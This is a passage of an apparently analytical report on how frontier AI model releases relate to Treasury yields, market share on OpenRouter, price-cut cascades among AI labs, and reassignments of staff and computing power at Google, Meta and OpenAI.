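| All 30 | Time shift | 8.0% | 15.0% |
| 17 faster | Permutation | 0.7% | 4.0% |
| 17 faster | Time shift | 3.0% | 12.0% |
| 13 slower | Permutation | 98% | 74% |
| 13 slower | Time shift | 100% | 100% |

The evidence is strongest for the faster releases over the shorter window, where the result passes both tests. The evidence for six-week persistence is weaker, because over the longer window only the result for the faster releases passes, and only on the permutation test.

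### Yields that fall before the release

Yields began to fall 10 to 15 trading days before the models came out. Using a similar regression, Björkegren found that the ten-year yield was 19.5 basis points lower 15 trading days after the release of a closed model, one whose weights the lab keeps private. Nearly two thirds of that fall, 12.5 points, had happened by the day before the release.

Leaks are one explanation. The British and American AI safety institutes, for example, tested OpenAI's o1 before its release. But it isn't clear that a few testers' impressions could move a market as large as US Treasuries.

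Releases might instead coincide with other events that lower yields. To check this, Andrews and Farboodi replaced their random dates with the dates of Federal Reserve meetings, technology conferences, economic reports and Treasury auctions. The fall in yields around faster releases was still statistically significant for long-dated bonds. Yields also still fell when they removed any one, two or three releases, although some removals made the fall insignificant.

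The weeks before one release are also often the weeks after another. The 16 release dates in 2025 were on average about 14 trading days apart, so a fall in yields that seems to anticipate one model could be a delayed reaction to the previous one. The regression can separate the two only if releases have similar effects.

Early movement also matters for research on rivals. If investors heard about a model two weeks before its release, competing labs probably had too. A study that compares rivals' behaviour before and after the release date would then treat part of their reaction as normal behaviour.

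### Why yields might fall on good news

Bond yields fell most around the releases that made forecasters expect general AI sooner, although simple theory predicts that faster AI progress will raise yields. In an earlier version of the paper, which covered only 2023 and 2024, Andrews and Farboodi suggested that investors might have begun to expect lower growth, or to think extremely good or bad outcomes less likely. In the 2026 version, they also discuss explanations in which growth expectations rise.

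With γ at 2, the standard model implies that each release lowered expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or 1.47 points over all 30 releases. If growth expectations didn't change, investors must have lowered their annual probability of extinction or abundance by 0.098 points per release, or 2.93 points in total. That would require them to have put the probability at 2.93 percent a year or more in 2022. Andrews and Farboodi find figures of this size surprisingly large and some of the model's assumptions implausible.

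A change in the probability of extinction or abundance also can't by itself explain the falls in yields. Ordinary Treasuries and TIPS would become equally irrelevant after either event, so a change in its probability should move their prices by the same proportion. But ordinary Treasuries gained relative to TIPS at long maturities, which suggests that expected inflation fell too.

Bond yields could fall even as growth expectations rise, depending on who benefits from AI. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes the abstract of a paper by Caleb Maresca, whose model has growth rising from 2 to 11 percent while the risk-free interest rate falls to near zero. In the model, AI shifts wealth towards people who own risky assets such as shares. The people whose saving sets the price of safe bonds may become poorer and therefore save more. In work by Ricardo Caballero,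 a similar result arises because AI enriches wealthy households, which save a larger share of their income.

Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron argue in The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that faster growth makes US government debt safer because it raises tax revenue much more than spending. They estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of annual growth would lower Treasury yields by about 70 basis points. Ten-year yields fell by 6.6 basis points in the three days around 17 releases, which on their figures would mean that expected annual growth rose by about 0.01 percentage points. Under the standard model, a similar fall would mean that expected growth had dropped. The price of insurance against a US government default hardly moved around the releases Andrews and Farboodi studied, which is some evidence against the debt explanation.

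*Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?*, by the investment firm PIMCO, attributes about half of the fall in yields to a lower term premium, the extra return investors demand for holding long-term bonds. The lower premium could reflect either greater demand for safe assets or safer government debt.

Other AI news has moved yields upwards. Newsroom America's *AI Bond Boom Lifts US Treasury Yields, AMRO Analysis Finds* (2026) reports that the ten-year yield rose by 3.8 basis points more than usual on days when large technology companies announced bond sales. These sales add to the supply of long-term debt and may also make investors expect more AI investment. But on 15 October 2026 the ten-year yield fell by 9 basis points despite high inflation figures. Yardeni (2026), in *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields*, attributed the fall to fears that AI would harm growth. A fall in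 yields can therefore accompany either hope or fear about AI. In the study of releases, the evidence on whether the news pointed to faster or slower AI progress comes from Metaculus forecasts, not bond yields.

### Open and closed models

Björkegren extended the analysis to 23 open-weight and 24 closed releases between late 2022 and August 2025. Yields fell around closed releases, rose around open ones, and hardly changed across the two groups combined. The table shows the total change in yields, in basis points, by 15 trading days after a release.

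| Treasury bond | Closed | Open | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-year | −19.8 | +11.6 | 31.4 |
| 10-year | −19.5 | +12.8 | 32.3 |
| 30-year | −17.6 | +12.8 | 30.4 |

The rises around open releases are less certain than the falls around closed ones, and in some checks he could not distinguish the rises from the general trend. The evidence for a difference between the two groups is stronger. When he repeatedly shuffled the labels "open" and "closed" among the release dates, few of the random splits produced as large a gap.

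This counts against the idea that yields measure news about AI progress in general, since open and closed models use similar technology. Investors may think that open models spread the gains more widely or lead more companies to borrow and invest in their own AI systems. The two groups' release dates may also differ in some way unrelated to AI.

Open models also tend to be weaker, and many come from China, but Björkegren found no consistent difference by capability, distance from the frontier or country. Unlike Andrews and Farboodi, he also found no consistent difference by the direction of the Metaculus forecast. This may be because his sample mixed open and closed releases, whose effects partly cancel out. Among closed releases alone, his estimates point the same way as theirs but are very imprecise. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases by Meta and DeepSeek, yields still fell around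 the faster releases, but the statistical support was weaker.

### Beliefs about progress and progress itself

A release can change what people believe about AI progress without changing the progress itself. If a lab finishes a model in January and launches it in April, investors and forecasters may learn in April that AI is further ahead than they thought. They would then revise their estimates even if no lab had changed its research. A release can also spur rivals without moving bond yields if investors already expected it to.

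Even an unexpected acceleration would be hard to detect. Suppose investors expect AI to add 3 percentage points to annual growth from 2032, and one lab's release leads a rival to bring that growth forward by a month. Consumption in 2036 would be 0.25 percent higher, which adds 0.025 percentage points to average annual growth over ten years. In the standard model with γ at 2, the ten-year real yield would rise by 5 basis points.

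If that yield ordinarily moves by about 6 basis points a day, its change over a 31-day window around a single release would have to exceed 65 basis points to be distinguishable from ordinary movement. The average change across 30 separate releases would have to exceed 12 basis points.

Even a larger movement in Treasury yields would not show which lab had sped up. After the three releases of November 2025, investors might have decided that Google was ahead of schedule, that OpenAI would now work faster to catch up, or that new chips were helping every lab. If each belief led investors to expect the same economic changes sooner by the same amount, yields would move in the same way.

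## Market share and prices after a rival's release

Bond yields provide little information about any one lab, but sales data can show a lab losing customers to a rival's new model. Such a loss gives the lab a motive to launch sooner, cut its prices or spend more on research, so it measures the pressure on the lab but not how the lab responds.

### How quickly models lose customers

Zhang and colleagues measured this pressure on the marketplace OpenRouter. They tracked 62 frontier model versions, each unchanged after launch, and calculated each version's share of weekly customer spending on models. They started counting four weeks after launch because customers take about that long to adopt a new model. The median version lost half its share in the next twelve weeks and three quarters in twenty. After a year, it had about 4 percent of its week-four share left.

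Customers leave faster in some fields than in others. In programming, which makes up half of the traffic that OpenRouter classifies by use, a frontier version's share of tokens halved in nine weeks. The same drop took about seven months in role-play, and in translation the share did not decline.

A lab can make up for these losses by launching new versions. If it stops, the demand model that Zhang and colleagues fitted to the data predicts that it loses share at a yearly rate of

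θ × (1 − s) × g

where θ is how strongly customers respond to capability (2.74), s is the lab's share (0.27 for a typical leading lab) and g is the rivals' yearly progress (1.03 standard deviations of capability). The result is about 2.1 on a logarithmic scale. At that rate, the lab would have about an eighth of its original share left after twelve months. Across twelve kinds of use, the formula's predictions for individual versions were close to the measured losses on average, though it failed for translation.

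Competitive pressure looks worse in market shares than in a lab's revenue. Spending on OpenRouter grew about twelvefold during a typical frontier version's first year, so the median version still on sale after a year earned only 8 percent less than at the start. But OpenRouter has grown faster than the largest AI developers, and if the market had grown only as fast as their revenue, the median version would have earned 67 to 78 percent less than at the start.

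### Why an event study of market share fails

To link these losses to rivals, Zhang and colleagues compared an older model's share before and after the release of each rival model that was better or only slightly worse. In the four weeks after such a release, the logarithm of the older model's share averaged 0.26 lower than in the four weeks before, a fall of about 23 percent.

In four-week windows without a comparable release, however, it fell by 0.24, or 21 percent. The average model on OpenRouter loses about 0.06 a week, or about 0.24 over four weeks.

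The quiet windows are a poor control group, so this result doesn't show that releases have almost no effect. Customers have to test a new model and adapt their software to it, and Zhang and colleagues estimate that it takes five and a half weeks for half of the eventual switching to happen. Many customers who left during a quiet window were therefore reacting to an earlier release. The 310 quiet windows also come mostly from models far behind the frontier. Zhang and colleagues found only three periods in which no frontier model faced a comparable release within two weeks.

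The same overlap appears before each release. Over the twelve weeks after a comparable release, the logarithm of a model's share fell by 0.84, but it had already been falling by about 0.05 a week. If that trend had continued, it would have produced 0.60 of the 0.84. Subtracting the trend would still not isolate the release's effect, because earlier rival releases helped cause the trend.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether more capable releases were followed by larger losses of market share, as would be expected if each release caused the losses after it. Across 18,347 pairs of an older model and a new rival, the older model's loss over eight weeks had no measurable relation to the new rival's capability or to the market share it won. The likely reason is that an average eight-week window contained three comparable releases, so a weak model released a week after a strong one would appear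 to have caused nearly the same loss.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet received more than 80 percent of customer spending on OpenRouter in early 2025, then lost three quarters of that share within four weeks in February and March. Rivals launched comparable models in those weeks, but Anthropic also released the model's successor, so the timing alone is not enough to attribute the loss to rivals.

### Attributing the losses by who gained

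Since timing can't identify the cause, Zhang and colleagues looked at which models gained the share that others lost. Their method works week by week:

1. Choose an anchor group of models that are at least 26 weeks old and whose list price did not change that week. Assume that customers find these models as appealing as before, except in comparison with the alternatives.
2. Measure how much share the anchor group lost. This shows how much the alternatives improved.
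3. Compare the frontier version with the anchor group. If it lost proportionally more, it lost some appeal of its own.
4. Divide the rest of its loss among the models that gained, in proportion to their gains.

In an invented example, new models take 5 percent of the market in one week: 4 points go to rivals' models and 1 to a new model from Lab A. The anchor group falls from 10 percent of the market to 9.5, and Lab A's older model from 20 percent to 19. Both have lost a twentieth of their share, so the older model's own appeal has not fallen. The method attributes four fifths of the older model's loss to rivals and one fifth to Lab A's new model.

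Zhang and colleagues applied this to the 28 frontier versions that were still on sale a year after entering the market. The median version had lost 91 percent of its share of tokens. On average, newer rival models accounted for 84 percent of the loss and the developer's own newer models for 14 percent. Price changes to older models accounted for almost none of it.

The estimate depends on the assumption that old models keep their appeal. The part attributed to rivals stays between 76 and 90 percent when the minimum age for the anchor group is set between 12 and 45 weeks. It drops to 53 percent at 52 weeks, but that setting leaves no anchor group for the first year of data. The method also assumes that a new model takes customers from all older ones in proportion to their size. When Zhang and colleagues let customers prefer to stay with the same developer, the part attributed to the developer's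 own newer models rose to about a third, while the rivals' part remained at 79 percent.

This is good evidence that rivals together put a lab under heavy pressure on OpenRouter, but it does not show which release caused the lab's losses or why the rivals launched when they did. Some of the gains attributed to rivals may come from models they launched in response to the lab itself.

### Launches in a growing market

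OpenRouter's customers can switch models unusually easily, and by 2026 its largest users were mainly coding agents and other AI agents. Companies that have tested one model thoroughly and built their systems around it probably switch more slowly.

The pattern is different for consumer apps. Cohen, Hage-Youssef and colleagues, in *Three Strategic Bets on AI's Future*, used app-store data on seven AI assistants from May 2023 to December 2025. The total number of daily users grew around all 15 major launches they examined, by an average of 13.7 percent over 30 days. When Anthropic launched Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ChatGPT gained users too. If launches bring new people into the market, a lab need not lose customers when a rival releases a model.

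However, this study has the same weakness as the event study of OpenRouter, because the normal trend can look like an effect of the release. The number of users roughly tripled over the period, which is about 4 percent a month if growth was steady, so nearly any 30 days would show growth. This makes each release look helpful to rivals, whereas the trend on OpenRouter makes each release look harmful to them. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their windows overlap and that they can't show that the launches caused the growth.

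The results are also compatible because a company can lose share while gaining customers. ChatGPT's share of daily users fell from 89 to 79 percent while its number of users grew from 122 million to 392 million. Whether OpenAI's managers felt pressure to respond depends on which figure they watched.

### Three measures of price

Cutting prices is one of the quickest responses to lost customers. A price-cut cascade is a series of cuts in which one company's cut causes the next. Whether researchers find one depends partly on which prices they compare.

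Comparing a new model's list price with its predecessor's shows how a lab positions its products, but the two models differ in quality. Tracking the price of a model that stays on sale avoids this problem, because the product stays the same and any price change is a deliberate decision. Quality-adjusted prices measure the price of a fixed level of capability, whichever model supplies it.

These measures can differ widely. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, it said the model matched Claude Fable 5.1 on most tasks, according to the Chinese financial news report *OpenAI和Anthropic开打“价格战”，同日推出“廉价模型”* (华尔街见闻, 2026). Opus 5.5 cost 60 percent less per token, while the price of Fable 5.1 did not change.

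Zhang and colleagues estimated the quality-adjusted price over a longer period by comparing models while holding constant their capability, their speed, how much text they can process at once, whether they are reasoning models, and whether they have open weights. The table shows yearly changes in this price on OpenRouter from February 2024 to October 2026.

| Measure | Change per year |
|---|---|
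| Quality-adjusted price | −71% |
| Average price paid per token | −17% |
| Continuing models, each counted equally | −14% |
| Continuing models, weighted by use | +11% |

The last figure is positive because two popular models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash, became more expensive after their low introductory prices ended. The average price paid fell much less than the quality-adjusted price because customers used much of the improvement to buy better models instead of cheaper ones.

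A study that measures only price cuts to continuing models will therefore miss most of the price competition on OpenRouter. A study of quality-adjusted prices may attribute an existing decline to a rival's release, because a price that falls 71 percent a year falls about 27 percent in an average quarter, with or without a notable release.

### China in May 2024

The clearest candidate for a cascade of price cuts began on 6 May 2024, when DeepSeek released its V2 model. The dates and prices below come from news reports of the time, when one yuan was worth about 14 US cents.

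| Date | Company | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 6 May | DeepSeek | New V2 model at 1 yuan for input and 2 yuan for output |
| 11 or 13 May | Zhipu | GLM-3-Turbo cut from 5 yuan to 1 (−80%) |
| 15 May | ByteDance | New Doubao model at 0.8 yuan |
| 21 May | Alibaba | Qwen-Long input cut from 20 yuan to 0.5 (−97%) |
| 21 May | Baidu | Ernie Speed and Ernie Lite made free |
| 22 May | iFlytek | Spark Lite made free |
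| 22 May | Tencent | Hunyuan-Lite made free, Hunyuan-Standard cut by 88% for input and 50% for output |

Baidu cut its prices four hours after Alibaba, according to KrASIA's *LLM prices hit rock bottom in China*. The South China Morning Post reported that Tencent's cuts also came within hours of iFlytek's. *Baidu Follows Alibaba's Steep LLM Price Cut* (Chen and Zheng, 2024) quotes Zhang Junlin, a research head at the social media company Sina Weibo, as saying that when one internet company cuts prices, the others must follow or fall behind. Most of these companies lowered the prices of models they were already selling, and none could have reduced its costs by 97 percent in a few hours, so at least the timing of the later cuts was almost certainly a response to competitors.

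It is less certain which competitor prompted the price cuts. KrASIA called DeepSeek V2 the catalyst, and ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* also traces the price war to DeepSeek's cheaper model design. But *The race to lead China's AI sector heats up* (Lim, 2024) described the cuts by Alibaba, Baidu and iFlytek as responses to ByteDance and did not mention DeepSeek. Alibaba's cut fits Lim's account a little better, since it came 15 days after DeepSeek's launch but only six after ByteDance's, and brought Alibaba's price to just below ByteDance's.

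DeepSeek may not have meant to start a price war. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, later said that the company "simply priced according to our costs" and had not expected such a sensitive reaction, according to ciw.news' *DeepSeek and the Reluctant Disruptor*. KrASIA's figures suggest that DeepSeek could earn a gross margin above 70 percent at those prices if its servers were busy enough, which is consistent with his account.

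The larger companies also had their own reasons to cut prices. BusinessLIVE (2024) reported that Chinese cloud-computing companies had already been in a price war for months. Several of them sell both AI models and cloud services, so they could afford to give a model away if it brought in cloud customers. An Alibaba executive, Liu Weiguang, told China Daily (2024) that the cuts were meant to speed up the use of AI. Without DeepSeek, these companies might have made similar cuts later that year.

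01.AI did not join the price cuts. Its head, Lee Kai-Fu, said on 21 May that the start-up would keep charging 20 yuan for its newest model. It had no cloud business to support, so it had more to lose from matching a free product.

The price war provides almost no evidence about research speed, since Baidu could make two finished models free within hours without doing any research.

### The eight weeks after R1

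DeepSeek's R1, whose release sent Nvidia's shares down 17 percent, was far cheaper to use than closed frontier models, so a price war might have seemed even more likely than it had in May 2024.

Zhang and colleagues looked for a price response in archived copies of OpenRouter's price list. Between 20 January and 16 March 2025, prices changed 1.1 times per model-year (one model on sale for a year), compared with 3.7 times outside this period. If all 246 paid models on the list had been available throughout the eight weeks, these rates would correspond to about 42 and 140 price changes. The list recorded only 17 price cuts, of which DeepSeek accounted for five, Meta for three, and all other developers combined for nine.

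The comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, because price changes became more common. The rate rose from 1.8 changes per model-year in 2024 to 2.8 in 2025 and 4.8 in 2026, partly because more independent companies began to host open-weight models and OpenRouter's price changed whenever it moved a model to another host. But even compared with the 2025 average, companies changed their prices unusually rarely in the weeks after R1.

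Prices shifted slightly in the direction one would expect from competition. Of the models on sale both before and after the release, the quarter that had been most expensive relative to DeepSeek's V3 model became 9 percent cheaper on average, and the quarter that had been cheapest became 5 percent more expensive. These changes are too small and mixed to amount to a general price war. They also cover only existing models, and labs could have responded with cheaper new ones, such as OpenAI's o3-mini.

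### An instrument that worked in every window

Zhang and colleagues also tried to use R1 to measure how much customers respond to price. Comparing expensive and cheap models is unreliable because the expensive ones may be better in ways that no test measures. Economists therefore look for an instrument, something that affects sales only by changing prices. If a cheap competitor suddenly appears and the prices of some models fall more than others in response, researchers can use those differences as an experiment.

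The instrument covered the eight weeks after R1's release, and its value for each model depended on how much more the model had cost than DeepSeek V3 before the release. Its F-statistic, which measures how well an instrument predicts prices, was 103, well above the threshold of 10 that economists commonly regard as adequate.

Labs had barely changed their prices, so the instrument was just predicting a model's price from its own earlier price. To check this, Zhang and colleagues repeated the procedure for 26 different eight-week windows, most of them unconnected with R1. The instrument passed the strength test in all 26, and the estimated response to price in the R1 window was in the middle of the range. When they allowed for the ordinary price and sales trends of expensive models, the instrument's F-statistic fell to 3.3.

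Anyone who examined only the R1 window would probably have concluded that the release provided a useful natural experiment. Researchers can check any claim that a release changed rivals' prices the same way, by applying the method to dates when nothing happened. If the estimated effect is equally strong on those dates, the method is not measuring the effect of the release.

### The price cuts of 2026

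OpenAI and Anthropic lowered their prices repeatedly in the second half of 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026) lists the changes up to the end of September. The table shows the main ones and Anthropic's changes of 7 October. Prices are in dollars per million tokens for input, output and cached input (text the model has recently processed), in that order. For a new model, the earlier price is its predecessor's.

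| Date | Model | Type of change | Earlier price | New price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Luna | Same model | 1 / 6 / 0.10 | 0.20 / 1.20 / 0.02 |
| 21 August | GPT-5.6 Sol | Same model, for three months | 5 / 30 / 0.50 | 4 / 20 / 0.40 |
| 1 September | Claude Fable 5.1 | New model | 10 / 50 / 1 | 10 / 50 / 0.25 |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Sol | New model | 4 / 20 / 0.40 | 2 / 10 / 0.20 |
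| 22 September | GPT-6 Luna | New model | 0.20 / 1.20 / 0.02 | 0.10 / 0.50 / 0.01 |
| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5 | New model | 5 / 25 / 0.50 | 4 / 20 / 0.20 |
| 29 September | GPT-6.1 Sol | New model | 2 / 10 / 0.20 | 2 / 10 / 0.10 |
| 7 October | Claude Haiku 5.5 | New model | 1 / 5 / 0.10 | 0.10 / 0.50 / 0.01 |
| 7 October | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Same model | Cached input 0.20 | Cached input 0.10 |

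Cached input has a low price, but a coding agent rereads the whole conversation at every step. Woolf estimates that this rereading accounts for 96 to 99 percent of the cost of running the agent. He also estimates that agents cost 70 to 75 percent less to run on Fable 5.1 than on Fable 5, but an index of only input and output prices would show no change between the two models.

The Anthropic and OpenAI launches on 22 September came within hours of each other, leaving too little time for either lab to change much more than its price in response. Nolan (2026) reports in *What AI slowdown?* that both labs attributed their price cuts to greater efficiency. Anthropic said that Opus 5.5 needed less computing power than Opus 5, and OpenAI cited improvements in caching and in running its models.

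The price changes of 7 October are better evidence of a response. The Chinese technology outlet 字母榜 notes in *Haiku 5.5发布，Anthropic开始撒钱* (2026) that Haiku 5.5 cost exactly as much as GPT-6 Luna in all three price categories, 15 days after Luna's launch. The prices match only for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens, the limit that Rijo gives for the 90 percent reduction in *Anthropic Haiku 5.5 costs 90% less than 4.5* (2026). On the same day, Anthropic halved the price of cached input for Sonnet 5.5, which then matched GPT-6.1 Sol's. Anthropic had launched Sonnet 5.5 only nine days earlier, and its costs are unlikely to have halved in that time.

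Even so, Anthropic had already said on 22 September that Haiku 5.5 would arrive in the coming weeks. OpenAI's launch that day may have influenced Haiku's price, but it can't have caused Anthropic to start developing the model. OpenAI had another launch on 7 October, which the Chinese business news outlet 第一财经 describes as a new interface for ChatGPT, not a cheaper model.

The two labs were also under pressure from others. Woolf thinks they were reacting to each other but doubts that this alone explains an 80 percent cut. A chart OpenAI published with the cut suggests Luna would otherwise have compared poorly with DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose price had fallen by about 75 percent in early June. 华尔街见闻 adds that Anthropic wanted more customers before going public, while OpenAI hoped to revive its growth after a slow start to the year.

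DeepSeek, by contrast, raised the prices of V4 Pro and V4 Flash to nearly four times their earlier level in the week of 31 August, according to data Zhang and colleagues collected. This increase doesn't fit a simple cascade, in which every price cut forces all competitors to follow.

### How falling costs imitate a cascade

Labs can cut prices within weeks of each other without reacting to each other's cuts. Suppose new chips reduce two labs' cost of serving a million tokens from $1.00 to $0.40. Each lab wants to keep 60 percent of its price as gross margin, so it lowers its price from $2.50 to $1.00 once its chips are installed. One lab finishes installing them on 1 June and the other on 10 June. Outsiders see two identical price cuts nine days apart and will probably describe the second as a response to the first.

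Profit margins would show the difference. In this example they stay at 60 percent, whereas a lab that matched the new price without cheaper chips would have no margin left. But labs don't publish the cost of running individual models.

For open-weight models, independent hosts' prices give a rough idea of what a model costs to run, since hosts run the same models without having paid to develop them. Zhang and colleagues found that the developer's price was typically 3.7 times that of the cheapest host, which implies a margin of about 73 percent. Hosts' prices helped predict which models were expensive but not when a particular model's price would change, so they can't show whether a given cut came from lower costs.

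Economic theory offers another rough check, because it limits how far competition alone should push prices down. In the model that Zhang and colleagues use, a lab that sets its launch price to maximise profit earns a margin of

1 ÷ (λ × (1 − S))

where S is the lab's market share and λ measures how sensitive customers are to price. If λ is 1.87, the value that fits a 73 percent margin, a lab with 27 percent of the market charges about 3.7 times its costs. If better rivals reduce its share to 14 percent, it should charge about 2.6 times its costs on its next model, a cut of 29 percent. Even a lab that had lost nearly all its customers would cut by only 43 percent.

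By this formula, competition can't explain price cuts of 80 or 90 percent unless costs also fell a great deal. However, the formula assumes that a lab tries to maximize profit on the model it is selling. A company that accepts losses to win customers, as Baidu presumably did with its free models, can cut prices much further.

### Price cuts and research spending

Even when a lab clearly cut its price because of a rival, the cut could raise or lower the lab's spending on research. The effect depends partly on whether the cut loses the lab money. In *State of AI*, a 10 percent lower price was associated with only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more use. At that rate, a lab that cut its price by 10 percent would lose more than 9 percent of its revenue. But the usage figure comes from comparing different models, and the expensive ones may be better.

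Zhang and colleagues instead followed closed models whose own prices changed. Their central estimate implies that a 10 percent price cut eventually raises use by nearly 10 percent, which lowers revenue by about 1 percent, with an uncertainty range from a 6 percent loss to a 5 percent gain. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* also found only small and statistically insignificant responses to the prices of open models after controlling for model, date and host. Price cuts on OpenRouter therefore probably don't pay for themselves, especially as the lab must also bear the cost of serving the extra use.

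Lower revenue does not necessarily reduce research, because the leading labs have not paid for their research out of sales. Figures that Zhang and colleagues use imply that in 2025 OpenAI had about $3.6 billion left after paying for the computing power to serve its users, and spent $8.3 billion on computing power for research. For Anthropic, the figures were about $1.5 billion and $4.1 billion. Investors covered much of the difference, so the effect of a price cut on research depends heavily on how investors interpret it. They may give more money to a lab that is gaining customers quickly, or they may conclude that AI will never be very profitable. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the financial software company Ramp, told Fortune that the price war was reducing both labs' ability to profit from their models.

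A rival's price cut also changes what a lab can expect to earn from a better model. In the demand model of Zhang and colleagues, customers weigh price against capability, so a price cut affects competitors in the same way as an improvement in capability. Depending on the estimate of price sensitivity, an 80 percent cut attracts customers as strongly as five to thirteen months of frontier progress. A rival's price cut could therefore discourage a lab from investing, just as falling behind in capability does in their model.

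Actual prices in 2026 may have given labs a reason to invest more. The prices of small models collapsed, but Anthropic and OpenAI still charged $10 for input and $50 for output for Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, a hundred times as much as for Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. A lab can try to escape the price war by building a model good enough to sell at the higher price. It might instead have its researchers make existing models cheaper to run, which could lower prices further without speeding up progress at the frontier.

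Efficiency gains could also free chips for research. If each answer takes less computing power, a lab can move some of its chips from serving customers to training its next model. But lower prices also encourage customers to use AI more, and the extra demand may take up all the chips the lab had saved. Woolf cites data from the cloud company Vercel in which the cost per token in autumn 2026 was 43 percent of its April level, yet customers' total spending had risen, which means they were using more than twice as many tokens.

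## Staff and computing power moved in response to a rival

A lab that responds to a rival by building a better model, rather than by cutting prices, needs more researchers and chips working on that model. Reassigning them changes the inputs to research, which makes it better evidence of acceleration than a launch date or a share price. But labs rarely disclose how large their teams are or how they divide their chips, so outsiders depend mostly on leaks.

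### Transfers, hires and new spending

Diversion is the quickest move, because a lab can transfer people and chips between its own projects within days.

Hiring from a rival takes longer, and it slows the rival at least for a while. Goldman (2025) reports in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* that by December 2025 dozens of leading OpenAI researchers had left for Meta's new superintelligence lab or for Thinking Machines, a start-up led by OpenAI's former technology chief. These moves redistribute researchers without adding any to the industry. The recruits also know what their old employer tried, so they can spread ideas that a release doesn't reveal.

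New spending adds to a lab's resources slowly, because a lab that orders chips the week after a rival's launch may wait many months for them. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that in March 2026 all the frontier companies were short of computing power for both research and customers. In the first months after a rival's release, a lab therefore has to take most of the extra computing power for one model from its other work.

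### Google after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. About three weeks later The New York Times, which had obtained internal memos and audio, reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". ITPro's *Google "upends" internal teams to counter threat posed by ChatGPT* quotes the newspaper as reporting that Google had reassigned teams from research, trust and safety, and other departments to develop and release AI products until a conference expected in May. There is little doubt about the cause, because a later memo, which CNBC obtained, told one AI team to "prioritize working on a response to ChatGPT", according to Fortune (2023).

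Whether the transfers sped up research is less clear. Bloomberg's sources, cited by The Decoder, said the code red meant adding generative AI within months to every Google service with more than a billion users. Adding a model to an existing service doesn't speed up the development of more capable models. The trust and safety transfers could also have reduced safety work even if Google developed nothing sooner.

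In 2025 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, gave a rare estimate of the counterfactual. Goldman quotes him as saying that "in a different world" Google would probably have launched its chatbot a few months later. He added that the product still had many problems when ChatGPT was released. Google therefore already had a chatbot, and his estimate concerns its launch, not its development. He was also speaking three years after ChatGPT's release and had an incentive to suggest that Google had been close behind.

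In April 2023 Google merged its two main AI research groups, Google Brain and DeepMind, into Google DeepMind. Pichai wrote that the combined group would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI", according to *Google ai deepmind brain merger*, a copy of a report by The Verge. Neither he nor DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, mentions ChatGPT in the quoted remarks. The merger came less than five months after ChatGPT's release, though. By December 2023 Google's Gemini model matched ChatGPT on several benchmarks, according to *Inside OpenAI's fragile lead in the AI race* (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025).

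The merger is more likely than the code red to have caused lasting acceleration, because it permanently changed how Google organised its frontier research. But Google might have merged the groups anyway. It had been reducing DeepMind's autonomy since buying the company in 2014, according to *Race to regain AI model supremacy* (2026), a Reuters report in The Business Times. Gemini's results also don't show how quickly two separate groups would have produced an equally good model.

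### Meta after DeepSeek R1

Within a week of R1's release in January 2025, The Information reported that Meta had assembled four "war rooms" of engineers to study DeepSeek. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Meta is reportedly scrambling ‘war rooms’ of engineers*, repeated the story on 27 January. Two teams looked at how DeepSeek trained and ran its models so cheaply, and a third looked at what training data it might have used. According to The Decoder, the fourth worked on restructuring Meta's own models.

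The teams were studying DeepSeek, so it is clearer here than in most other cases that DeepSeek was the cause. Meta wanted to learn from R1, but while the engineers studied it, they had less time for Meta's next Llama model. The net effect on Llama could have been positive or negative.

### OpenAI's code red of December 2025

Sam Altman sent the code red memo on Monday 1 December, though news reports often date the code red to 2 December. He sent it 13 days after Google released Gemini 3 Pro and a week after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, near the end of a series of closely spaced launches. The Information published the memo's contents first, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) added details from people familiar with the matter.

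Altman postponed work on advertising, on AI agents for shopping and health, and on Pulse, a personal assistant. He wanted staff to improve ChatGPT's personalization, image generation, speed and reliability, according to MacRumors' *Sam Altman Declares 'Code Red' for ChatGPT, Delays OpenAI Advertising Plans* (2025). Invezz (2025) reported that he set up daily calls between the teams responsible and encouraged employees to switch projects temporarily.

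The link to Gemini 3 is well documented. According to Goldman, Altman told staff in the memo that a forthcoming OpenAI model beat Gemini 3 in internal tests, and he had warned them a week earlier about "rough vibes" from Google's resurgence. The evidence for a link to Opus 4.5 is much weaker, because press accounts mention Anthropic as a competitor but quote no passage from the memo that mentions the model.

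Most of Altman's priorities concerned the product, such as faster replies, which make ChatGPT more attractive without making the underlying model more capable. The best evidence that OpenAI also wanted faster research comes from its chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap. He told a conference the following week that much of the code red was about "the rate at which we see improvement" in chosen areas of the models (Fortune, 2025).

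By contrast, the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman also told teams to pause work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), the company's long-term goal, and on the Sora 2 video app, according to Keegan in *OpenAI races to release updated ChatGPT in response to Gemini*. If so, some of the extra effort on ChatGPT came at the expense of longer-term research.

Kahn and colleagues report that OpenAI had earlier declared code reds over DeepSeek and Claude. Rogelberg (2025) reports in *Sam Altman says he’s ‘0%’ excited to be CEO* that Altman expected to declare one or two a year. If each lasted six to eight weeks, OpenAI would spend between 12 and 31 percent of its time in a code red. Rivals launch models so often that nearly every code red would begin soon after a competitor's release.

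The size of OpenAI's reaction also didn't depend on measured damage. Windows Central reported that Altman later indicated Gemini 3 had affected ChatGPT's usage less than OpenAI had feared. A study that predicted staff reassignments from customer losses could therefore have missed this code red.

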